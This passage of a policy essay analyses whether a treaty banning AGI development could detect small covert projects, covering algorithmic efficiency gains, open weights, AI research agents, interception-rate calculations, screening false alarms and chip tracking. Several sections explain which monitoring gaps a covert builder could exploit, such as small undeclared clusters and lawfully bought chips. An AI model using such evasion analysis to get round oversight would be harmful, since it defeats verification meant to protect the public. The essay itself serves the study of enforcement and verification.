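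The greater difficulty for the builder is that both changes have already happened. Any system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today already uses a transformer and the corrected training rule, so the next thousandfold efficiency gain has to come from something else. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year as developers use more compute, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2×. Rapid progress measured from an old baseline therefore doesn't guarantee any further progress from the present one.

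The improvements that work equally well at every size made up roughly a tenth of the total. If only these remained, a pace of 3× a year would fall to about 1.12×, and the thousandfold gap would take 63 years to close.

The evidence for such a sharp slowdown is weak, however.

 

Writing for Epoch AI, Ho notes that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and under 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so their conclusions about large models depend on extrapolating by around five orders of magnitude. They also ran no experiments on data, and their study stops in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Ho observes that models improved over the following years even when training compute grew little, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

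### Could a small team invent the missing methods?

Someone has to discover each improvement, and under a ban on publishing AI research, a covert builder might have to do it alone. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute such discoveries take. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated how much compute the experiments in the original paper used and how fast the hardware was.

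Researchers limited to eight H100s could have developed about half of the 36 innovations. About half could also have been developed with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Nine needed almost no training because they were faster ways to do mathematically identical calculations, but some of these still needed many chips for testing. Testing ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among many processors, used hardware equal to about fifty H100s.

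Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, but Gundlach and colleagues expect that they may slow it substantially. The transformer shows how both could be partly right. Barnett estimates that its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. One H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could repeat all of their training runs in a little over a day. But the transformer's largest benefits appear only in much larger models. A small team might therefore invent the next transformer and fail to see its importance, because its advantage would look modest on the few chips they had.

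The Chinchilla correction was much harder to find with little compute. Byrnes points out that researchers needed many very large training runs to discover it.

Barnett's count probably understates how much computing power invention takes. He could include only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and many of the later tests that showed an idea still worked in larger models. He also couldn't count the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. His total combines the work of many separate groups, so although a small cluster would have been enough for any one of the eighteen inventions, that doesn't mean one small team could have made them all.

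The compute used to develop new methods is rising too. It grew by about 2.5× a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. If that continued until 2028, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take eight H100s ten years. But researchers with few chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that need only a few, and Barnett thinks strict caps could push them to do so.

### The draft treaty's limits

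The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to sixteen H100s undeclared. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year.

| Limit in the draft treaty | Time for sixteen H100s to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP: a new model needs approval | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP: further training of an older model becomes illegal | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP: training a new model becomes illegal | 5 years |

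Scher and colleagues give shorter times because they assume the chips work about 2.5 times as fast. That is slightly above Nvidia's rated speed at standard precision, so a builder would need less precise arithmetic to reach it.

On either assumption, the owner of an undeclared cluster could break two of the three rules within a year, and no inspector would be on site to notice. The outright ban on new models above 10²⁴ FLOP holds up better, because the sixteen chips would need five years to reach that threshold and few people would run a secret project for that long. But algorithmic progress would weaken the ban quickly. If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, then in about eighteen months a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take only 2 × 10²³, which the sixteen chips could perform in a year. At 1.57× a year, that reduction would take three and a half years.

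If the treaty's limits on research cut progress to 1.12× a year, the sixteen-chip allowance would stay safe by this measure for nearly fifteen years. If secret or foreign research kept progress at 10× a year, the allowance would stay safe for less than nine months.

### Starting from open weights

Someone who downloads DeepSeek-V3 gets the result of a training run that would have taken eight H100s thirty years. The remaining step is post-training, which Barnett notes has generally used much less compute than pre-training, although this may change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Post-training can also improve a model a lot. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that teaching models to reason at length improved them as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. But the resulting models need more compute for every answer, which is a serious drawback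 for someone with only a few chips.

A small actor could also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT and took about 3 per cent as much compute to train.

Distillation makes an existing capability cheaper to copy, but it doesn't by itself give the copy abilities that the original lacked. A small actor could therefore use it to obtain an AGI only after someone else had built one and had either released the weights or let people collect its answers. A ban that prevented the first AGI would also prevent small actors from obtaining one this way.

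A ban might also slow catch-up progress more generally. According to Epoch AI's review, distillation and other synthetic data are likely reasons why training a model to a given capability now takes so much less compute. If larger developers stopped producing stronger models, small ones would have no better models to learn from, and rates such as 16× or 60× a year might not last. Ho is unsure how much of the progress distillation and synthetic data explain, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast gains.

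A lone researcher or small team might still build AGI if an open model already has most of what an AGI needs and a clever addition would supply the rest. Nobody has shown that such an addition exists, but if one does, the compute barrier would do little to stop them from using it.

### Could AI agents replace a research team?

A small team is short of people as well as chips. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, might make up for some of the missing staff. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, an early agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent.

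Agents may be especially well suited to improving data. Patel and Han relay AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that many past gains were of a kind automated researchers could find by experiment. An agent could filter the text in several ways, train a small model on each version and keep the version that worked best. This would be valuable help if data has been the main source of progress at small scale, as Patel and Han's results suggest.

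A small actor with unlimited skilled help would still have only a few chips to test ideas on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four inputs that could hold back automated AI research: human labour (if agents can do only part of the work), compute for experiments, compute for running the agents, and compute for training the improved model. A small actor is short of all three kinds of compute. If it has eight H100s, for example, and runs its agents on some of them, it has fewer left for experiments.

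How much that matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They used changes in the ratio of research compute to staff, as wages rose relative to the price of compute, to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is above 1, researchers can largely make up for missing compute by thinking harder and designing better experiments, while if it is below 1, extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do.

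The first model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so labour and compute replace each other easily. The second model allowed for researchers having to test ideas at close to the size of the leading models. It gave −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The second model counts experiments as

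E = x × (research compute / compute to train a leading model),

where x is the benefit of learning from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. With eight H100s and a target of 10²⁶ FLOP, a small actor has E = 1,000 × 10²³ / 10²⁶ = 1. It could run one useful experiment a year, however many agents it had. Under the first model, a large supply of agents might overcome much of that disadvantage.

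The data cannot settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption almost fixes the number of experiments in the second model in advance, and they warn that that model's result could be badly wrong. Their data also comes from large companies before AI did much of the research, so it is weak evidence about one person working with many agents.

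### A method that needs little compute

The human brain learns to do science, run companies and build rockets without a data centre. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that this proves there is a much more efficient kind of learning algorithm that researchers have not yet found. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less a single learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. He says the design must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the human genome, and because evolution had little time to change it after the human line split from the chimpanzees.

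Byrnes expects AGI to come from an algorithm of this kind and not from language models, which he thinks will never reach superintelligence. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text. A brain-like system would work things out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero learned from scratch without copying human players. His guesses about such a system are extreme:

- One gaming graphics card could train it from scratch and run it at human speed.
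- A training run would take perhaps a couple of weeks.
- Once the method was clearly relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of further research.
- It will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, "but who knows really".

If Byrnes is right, the draft treaty's compute limits would not apply to the most dangerous project. An undeclared cluster of sixteen H100s would take 18 days to reach the lowest training limit, so someone could run the whole cluster for two weeks without needing approval. Only the restrictions on research would cover the work, and he thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate people who experiment with toy models and publish the results. He expects that tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence once the method was known.

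The brain is good evidence that some physical system can learn this way, but much weaker evidence that a gaming card could. Byrnes's estimate of the hardware needed depends on what he believes the brain computes. He defends that view elsewhere, but neuroscientists still disagree about how the cortex works. A person also takes decades to reach adult ability, and Byrnes assumes that engineers could speed this up enormously by running the learning in parallel.

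One objection is that such a profitable method would already have been found if it existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this size are rare, but he mentions wheeled suitcases as a simple idea that people overlooked for years. Mathematicians have also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize, and the proof might still be short. These examples show that a simple discovery can take a long time, but they don't make any particular small team more likely to discover the method.

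Byrnes's figure of 0 to 30 person-years counts only the work that remains once the new method is already doing impressive things that language models can't. He says that getting that far takes most of the effort. Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars on the problem without success. A lone researcher could finish the job with few resources only after someone had made the central discovery.

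The three routes would give an enforcer very different amounts of warning. It could track the falling cost of training from scratch by repeating experiments like those of Patel and Han each year, and tighten the limits on chips as the gap closed. It could test each open model before or soon after its release. But a brain-like method might look like an obscure academic project until a year or two before it produced a superintelligence, or even until the final training run. By then, the enforcer might only be able to monitor the people who understood the method.

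## How many people would have to be watched, and how reliably?

As long as a covert project needs rare skills and expensive chips, an enforcer has few people to watch. In their commentary on the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues estimate the sizes of several groups that might include a violator.

| Group | Estimated size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds | The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget |
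| Technical staff of leading AI companies | 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models total 2,708, and some companies publish no list |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | Ten companies employ 896,000 people |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | 8 million people use the model-sharing site Hugging Face |
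| Professional software developers | 47 million | An estimate for 2025 |

Aaron Scher and colleagues think there are few enough top researchers that states could track a significant fraction of them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher puts the number of people relevant to frontier development between thousands and tens of millions, and considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. That estimate fits a world in which people still do most AI research and few of them can advance the frontier.

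None of these counts measures the ability to build AGI. The million hardware employees probably include only a few thousand crucial researchers, but company staff lists also miss people who have retired or who learned the subject at home.

The number of people who would have to be watched grows as AGI becomes easier to build. If a gaming computer could train an AGI, skilled people would no longer need access to a data centre. If someone also published a working method, basic programming skills might be enough, and the group could grow from tens of thousands to tens of millions. Once AI agents could do the research, a covert project would need compute but no human experts. The enforcer would then have to consider everyone with a suitable computer and a copy of a capable model.

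A headcount leaves out AI agents. Someone running a thousand copies of an AI researcher counts as one person, although the copies could make a covert attempt to build AGI much more likely to succeed. Scher points out that AI systems are trivial to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. They also replace human colleagues, any of whom might have reported the project.

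### Would a criminal ban leave fewer people to watch?

Most people who could break a ban on AI research would probably obey it. Scher informally estimates that making the research a crime would cut total effort on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. He argues that people and companies usually comply with the law, partly because they fear detection and punishment, which could include prison. He also expects the work to acquire a strong social stigma and investors to withdraw. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is.

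A fall in total effort doesn't show how many covert projects would remain. Large companies account for much of the present effort, and they would find it hardest to continue unnoticed. If the work of 30,000 full-time researchers fell by 99 per cent, the work of 300 would remain. Those 300 might all be in one secret government laboratory, or each might be working alone. Whoever continued would also tend to be more determined and more careful than those who stopped, so the enforcer's task would not shrink as much as total effort.

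### The required interception rate

The interception rate is the share of forbidden attempts that an enforcer stops before they succeed.

Suppose that N people are capable of making an attempt and that a share a of them try each year. An attempt that nobody stops succeeds with probability s, and the enforcer intercepts a share d of all attempts. Each year N × a attempts begin, a fraction 1 − d of them escape interception, and a fraction s of those succeed. Over T years, the expected number of successes is N × a × s × (1 − d) × T. If the attempts are independent and the rates stay constant, the chance that none succeeds is

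exp(−N × a × s × (1 − d) × T).

The physician John Sotos used nearly the same formula to study engineered plagues. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) gives the chance that a civilisation survives for y years as (1 − P)^(E × y), where E is the number of people or organisations able to end civilisation and P is the chance that each of them does so in a given year. P corresponds to a × s × (1 − d). When P is small, the formula is almost exactly exp(−E × P × y).

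Nobody knows the true values for covert AGI. For illustration, suppose that one capable person in 10,000 tries each year, that an unhindered attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and that the enforcer wants a 99 per cent chance of getting through thirty years without a single success. With 30,000 capable people, three attempts begin each year, and the expected number of successes over thirty years is 0.9 if nobody intervenes. To reach the target, the enforcer must reduce that number to −ln(0.99), or about 0.01. So

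1 − d = 0.01005 / 0.9 ≈ 0.011,

and the interception rate has to be about 98.9 per cent. With 30 million capable people, the expected number of successes is 900, and the required rate rises to about 99.999 per cent.

| Capable people | Attempts in 30 years | Chance of no success without interception | Interception rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 15 | 86% | 93.3% |
| 30,000 | 90 | 41% | 98.9% |
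| 70,000 | 210 | 12% | 99.5% |
| 1 million | 3,000 | Practically zero | 99.97% |
| 30 million | 90,000 | Practically zero | 99.999% |

In every row, the enforcer can miss only about one attempt in thirty years, because each missed attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the target allows a total risk of 1 per cent. An enforcer who stopped nine attempts in ten would have a 91 per cent chance of going thirty years without a successful attempt if 30,000 people were capable, and practically no chance if 30 million were.

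A stricter target or a longer ban raises the required interception rate further, and any rate below 100 per cent leaves some risk. For 30,000 people, a 99.9 per cent chance that no attempt succeeds would require the enforcer to stop about 99.9 per cent of attempts. If the enforcer kept the original rate of 98.9 per cent but the ban lasted 300 years, the chance that no attempt succeeds would fall to 90 per cent.

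In the example, each capable person has a one-in-a-million chance per year of succeeding if nobody intervenes (1 in 10,000 × 1 in 100). *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies the same figure to biotechnology. About 180,000 people wrote five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, civilisation's median survival time would be 3.8 years. If creating the plague required money and equipment that only 2,755 entities had, the median would rise to 251 years. Controls on AI chips are meant to reduce the number of capable actors in a similar way.

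### How much depends on the guesses

The chance that an attempt succeeds matters as much as the number of people. If a small actor's unhindered attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing AGI, rather than 1 in 100, there would be a 99.1 per cent chance that none of 30,000 people succeeded in thirty years, even if nobody watched them. If a method worked half the time, the enforcer would have to stop 99.98 per cent of attempts. Easier methods would probably also increase the number of capable people and the share who try.

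The share who try could easily be higher than one in 10,000. If Scher's lower figure meant that 1 per cent of 30,000 researchers carried on, and each made one attempt a year, there would be 300 annual attempts instead of three, and the required interception rate would be 99.99 per cent. That probably overstates the problem, since much illegal research would improve one component or test one idea rather than attempt to build a whole AGI.

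Many people outside Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would also try. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that the unilateralist's curse affects even a group whose members all want what is best for everyone.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. In the worked example, each attempt has a separate 1 per cent chance of success, so with enough attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed. But the 1 per cent could instead describe uncertainty about whether small-scale AGI is possible. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that no small actor can succeed during the thirty years, and a 1 per cent chance that every unhindered attempt will. Then the chance of no success is at least 99 per cent however many people try, and the enforcer meets the target without stopping anyone.

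In a less extreme version, there is a 10 per cent chance that small-scale AGI is possible, and if it is, each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. The average chance of success per attempt is still 1 per cent, but 30,000 people would now require an interception rate of 98.8 per cent, almost the same as before. An enforcer could justify doing without interception only if it were very confident that small actors cannot succeed.

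Detection failures may also be linked. If violators found a way to avoid all monitoring and used it for a year before the enforcer noticed, the 30,000 people would make three unhindered attempts, with a 3 per cent chance of at least one success. The 30 million would make 3,000 attempts, and at least one would almost certainly succeed. This could happen even if the enforcer's average detection rate over many years was high.

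Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verification regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its least effective part, because a rational violator will choose to evade that part. Suppose an enforcer catches 99.9 per cent of people who buy chips for a covert project but only half of those who use computers they already own. Well-informed builders will use their own computers, and the enforcer will catch only half of them. With 30,000 capable people, the chance of thirty years without a success would then be 64 per cent. However, Baker and colleagues are writing about states, which can study a regime closely, and a lone researcher may not know where its weak points are.

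The number of capable people is unlikely to stay constant. Sotos extends his model to a growing number of actors, and the same method works here. If the number grew by about 26 per cent a year, from 30,000 to 30 million over the thirty years, the enforcer would need an average interception rate of 99.992 per cent. Nine-tenths of the risk would come in the last ten years, so early success would be little evidence that the system could cope later.

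### Deterrence can work with less detection

The formula treats the share of people who try as fixed, but people may be less likely to try if they expect to be caught. A ban could therefore deter many attempts that its enforcer would have failed to stop.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a model of two countries that agree to pause AI development to calculate how likely detection must be to deter cheating. A country receives a payoff of 2.5 if it complies, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if its rival catches it in time to respond. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which equals the payoff for complying when p is about 32 per cent. Above that threshold, a country that compares average payoffs has no reason to cheat, although about 68 per cent of attempts would still succeed at the threshold itself.

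Gan assumes that evidence of cheating turns up at a constant average rate, so the chance of detection within w months is 1 − exp(−m × w), where m is the average number of findings per month. If the rival has twelve months to respond, an average of one finding every 31 months is enough to deter cheating. Stopping 98.9 per cent of attempts within the same time would take a finding every 2.7 months, or about twelve times as much monitoring. Stopping 99.999 per cent would take roughly one finding a month.

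By these numbers, the enforcer could reach the higher interception rate with only a modest increase in the monitoring of each project. If the population grew from 30,000 to 30 million, it would need to monitor each project about two and a half times as intensely, though it would have to monitor a thousand times as many people. The calculation works only if every covert project keeps producing detectable evidence, because more searching won't find a project that leaves no trace in the places an enforcer looks.

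The payoffs are invented, as Gan says, and a small actor might value success far more than his hypothetical countries do. Someone who expected an AGI to cure every disease might value it at 100 instead of 3.2. With the other payoffs unchanged, deterring that person would require a 98.5 per cent chance of detection, almost as high as the interception rate for 30,000 people.

Among everyone else, deterrence could greatly reduce the number of attempts. If a 32 per cent chance of detection persuaded 99 of every 100 potential violators not to try, the share of people who try each year would fall from one in 10,000 to one in a million. With 30,000 capable people, the chance that nobody succeeds in thirty years would then be 99.4 per cent, enough to meet the target. With 30 million, it would be 0.2 per cent. Deterrence might therefore be enough while few people can build AGI, but if very many could,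 there would still be many attempts to intercept.

### False alarms

An enforcer has to find an attempt before intercepting it. In a large population with few violators, even a very accurate test will flag mostly innocent people.

Suppose the enforcer screens 30 million people, of whom 30 are running forbidden projects. Its test correctly flags 99 per cent of the guilty and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent. It therefore flags about 30 guilty people and 30,000 innocent ones, so a flagged person has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being guilty. Repeating the screening every year for thirty years would produce about 900,000 false alarms.

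This ratio depends heavily on the number of violators. At the earlier rate of one in 10,000, there would be 3,000 violators among the 30 million people, and the test would flag only about ten innocent people for each violator it caught. But it would also miss 30 violators a year, while the target allows about one miss in thirty years.

Existing methods for detecting hidden guilt are much less accurate than this imaginary test. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) includes a calculation for 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. The results depend on how strong a reaction examiners require to fail someone.

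| Setting of the polygraph test | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the council's committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but thought polygraphs used for screening were less accurate than that. It also warned that trained spies might control the reactions the machine measures. It found no alternative technique that performed better.

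If half of 10,000 suspects in a criminal investigation are guilty, 83 to 98 per cent of those who fail the same test are guilty, depending on its setting. Among the employees, the figure is 0.5 to 5 per cent. The National Research Council committee concluded that the share of guilty people in the group affects the number of false alarms per real case far more than the test's accuracy or setting. An enforcer would therefore get far fewer false alarms per real case by testing people it already had some reason to suspect.

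Demanding near-zero risk means investigating more innocent people. Screening usually involves giving each person a score and investigating everyone above a threshold. Some innocent people will score higher than some guilty ones, so lowering the threshold to miss fewer of the guilty also brings more innocent people above it. Only a more accurate test can reduce missed offenders and false alarms at the same time.

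In the committee's simple model, the scores of guilty and innocent people follow two bell curves of the same width. Applying it to the imaginary test shows how quickly false alarms increase as the enforcer lowers the threshold.

| Share of the guilty caught | Share of the innocent flagged | Innocent people flagged among 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 30,000 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 300,000 |
| 99.99% | 4.5% | 1.3 million |
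| 99.999% | 12.5% | 3.7 million |

With 30 violators a year, an enforcer would have to catch about 99.9 per cent of them to meet the thirty-year target, and would flag 300,000 innocent people at each screening. With 3,000 violators a year, it would have to catch 99.999 per cent, and would flag one innocent person in eight. These numbers depend on the bell-curve model, which may describe real evidence poorly at such extremes.

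Screening fewer people would flag fewer innocent people at any threshold. At the original setting, the hypothetical test would flag only 30 innocent people among 30,000. An enforcer could keep the group this small only while AGI still required rare skills or hardware.

Further investigation could clear most of the innocent people who are flagged. Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with an imperfect test because they can give a better one to patients who test positive. The committee found no such follow-up for the polygraph, and recommended that if agencies used it for screening at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation. Scher thinks that even an unreliable lie detector could help an enforcer decide whom to investigate further. Investigators looking for covert AGI work might be able to search a suspect's computers. If a second test wrongly flagged 1 per cent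 of innocent people, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, it would reduce 30,000 false alarms to 300.

But a violator would now have two chances to escape. If each test caught 99 per cent of violators, the two together would catch only 98 per cent. For the two together to catch 99.999 per cent, each could miss no more than about one violator in 200,000.

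## How could a small covert project be detected?

To suspect a covert AI project, an enforcer needs evidence, which is either something another person knows or something the project leaves behind, such as a sales record or a folder of code. Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists the evidence a treaty body could collect. Scher asks how governments could check that nobody was doing banned research, but leaves open which research should be banned.

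He has three kinds of violator in mind:

- a secret state project, whose staff are very good at security and may have a hidden data centre;
- an established organisation that the authorities already know, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is highly competent at AI and generally obeys the law;
- rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, who may have ideological motives.

Small actors mostly fall into Scher's category of rogue academics. He expects that if they make progress at all, it will either be slow and involve many contributors or come from a new approach to AI. Most of the 28 mechanisms he catalogues are better suited to other kinds of violators.

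| Group | Mechanisms | Examples | What the enforcer must know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, sting operations | Sometimes nothing |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, advance registration of research plans | Which organisations and researchers to monitor |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what people ask AI models to do | Where the chips are |
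| Non-proliferation | 3 | Keeping algorithms secret, stopping the spread of AIs that can do AI research | Who holds the dangerous models and methods |

Seventeen of the 28 measures apply only to organisations, researchers or chips that the enforcer has already found. One of the eight aimed at covert projects is a public declaration by world leaders that joining such a project is a serious offence, even for people following orders. Scher cites a 1973 directive in which the head of the CIA told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A declaration like this might stop a civil servant from helping a secret state project, but a lone researcher isn't acting under orders.

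### Colleagues and strangers

A whistleblower programme relies on someone who knows about the project reporting it. Scher recommends secure channels, including anonymous ones, and strong incentives. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, the informants' tips must have led to at least $6.7 billion in penalties, so insiders do report their employers when the reward is large enough. Rewards under an AI ban would need another source of funding, because a team of five may have too little money to pay a substantial fine. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also protect contractors and suppliers who came forward, and cancel any non-disclosure agreement that prevented them from reporting.

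Baker and colleagues write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the effectiveness of whistleblowing is unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. If each member of a two-year project independently has a 5 per cent chance per year of reporting it, a project with 100 members is practically certain to be reported (1 − 0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 99.997 per cent), while one with five members has a 40 per cent chance. The real chance for the smaller project is probably lower, since five people who chose one another for secret work are likely to be more loyal than a hundred employees.

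A lone worker has no colleague to report them. A relative or landlord still might, but they would have to notice the work and understand what it was.

Officials would also interview researchers who haven't volunteered information but whose skills or past work make them likely violators. They would ask whether these researchers had done any forbidden research since the ban began. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. If the suspects work as a team, investigators can compare their accounts and look for contradictions, which they can't do with a lone suspect.

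Scher would add polygraphs, which the CIA and the National Security Agency require for all their staff. Polygraphs are unreliable, whether the project involves one person or five.

Sting operations can catch people whom nobody suspected. An officer pretends to be recruiting for a covert project, or looking to rent chips for one, and waits to see who agrees. Police already use stings against drug dealers, terrorists and people trying to obtain weapons of mass destruction. Stings work when a project needs something from a stranger, so a team of five that wants another engineer or more hardware is vulnerable. They do little against a person who already has everything the work requires.

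### Intelligence work and searches

Intelligence agencies could intercept the communications of known high-risk people, trace payments for chip rentals and hiring, and talk to people close to them. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START expressly allow states to monitor one another by their own technical means. A team of five has to communicate, which gives an agency something to intercept if it is monitoring even one member. A person working alone has much less reason to mention the project to anyone.

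*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades espionage, whistleblowing and the tracking of key researchers as highly ready, meaning that they face no technical obstacle. It gives a medium grade to monitoring researchers' computers and other research activities. These grades describe whether governments could start soon. Baker and colleagues instead assess how well the methods would work, and they rate intelligence activities, like whistleblowers and interviews, as having "unclear effectiveness".

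Finding people who are on no list is harder, because the agency first has to work out who might be doing the research. Agencies have faced a similar task when searching for hidden programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. Scher thinks AI research is more difficult to detect than those programmes were, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

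The weapons searches have a mixed record. A report on a Princeton workshop, *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), notes that Iraq carried on undeclared nuclear activities for years, mostly outside the scope of routine international inspections. In the early 2000s, the United States and Britain made the opposite mistake, accusing Iraq of weapons programmes on grounds that proved unfounded. Both errors concerned a state, a far larger target than a few people with computers.

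Once investigators have a suspect, a search may be the best way to confirm the suspicion. Research is difficult enough that even someone working alone benefits from writing down ideas and results, so a search of the suspect's files and computers may well turn up a record. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve the warrants, to keep states from going easy on their own citizens or prying into one another's affairs.

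The draft treaty models its inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal. No state has ever requested one. Under the draft, the Executive Council must unanimously approve each inspection, the host must grant access within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. Those terms were written for disputes between governments about large sites. If screening left 300 innocent people under suspicion each year, as in the earlier example with two tests, domestic police would have to do nearly all the searching.

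Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects, including secret state projects as well as small ones. Both methods depend largely on people talking to one another, so they lose much of their effectiveness against a team of five and most of it against one person.

### Chips and electricity

The other evidence is physical. New AI chips are relatively easy to follow because only a few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure every new chip goes to a monitored site, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the first two to remain feasible even if a dangerous system needs much less compute, since inspectors can follow each chip from the factory. The search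 for hidden chips fails first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings, employ few people and attract little attention, and there are many more buildings to check.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI, a research organisation that had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. If 1 per cent of those 3.36 million chips were in groups of eight, there would be 4,200 such groups. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't always reveal where they are. Epoch had identified the buildings that held 15 per cent of all the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

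A government could do better, because it can demand sales records and compel owners to register. The hidden stock would also gradually shrink if no new chips escaped tracking, since AI chips are typically in use for only a few years. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis. If a covert project could use those, tracking data-centre chips would not find it.

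Scher and colleagues rate eleven ways for a government to find or round up clusters of AI chips on its own territory. In the table, "good" means very useful, and "partial" means somewhat useful but not reliable. Sizes are in H100-equivalents.

| Method | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Good | Partial | – | – |
| Monitoring electricity use | Partial | – | – | – |
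| Sales and supply records | Good | Good | Partial | Partial |
| Inspections | Good | Good | Good | Partial |
| Interviews and informants | Good | Good | Good | Partial |
| Whistleblower programmes | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Compulsory registration | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Buying or storing people's chips | – | Partial | Good | Good |
| Monitoring the black market | – | Partial | Good | Good |
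| Sting operations | – | – | Good | Good |
| Tracking software on the chips | – | – | Partial | Partial |

Four detection methods still rate as good at sixteen chips. Two of them, registration and payment schemes, depend on owners coming forward, and the other two, stings and black-market monitoring, catch people who trade illegally. Someone who bought the chips lawfully before the ban and didn't report them could be found only through sales records or an informant, and both are only partly reliable at that size. Illegal trade is a large target, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

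Electricity use reveals a large data centre. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and the world had roughly 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, chiefly because cooling equipment distinguishes them from other buildings. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, as in the first estimate, eight H100s would draw about 10 kilowatts, which is a thousandth of that limit and similar to a home charger for an electric car.

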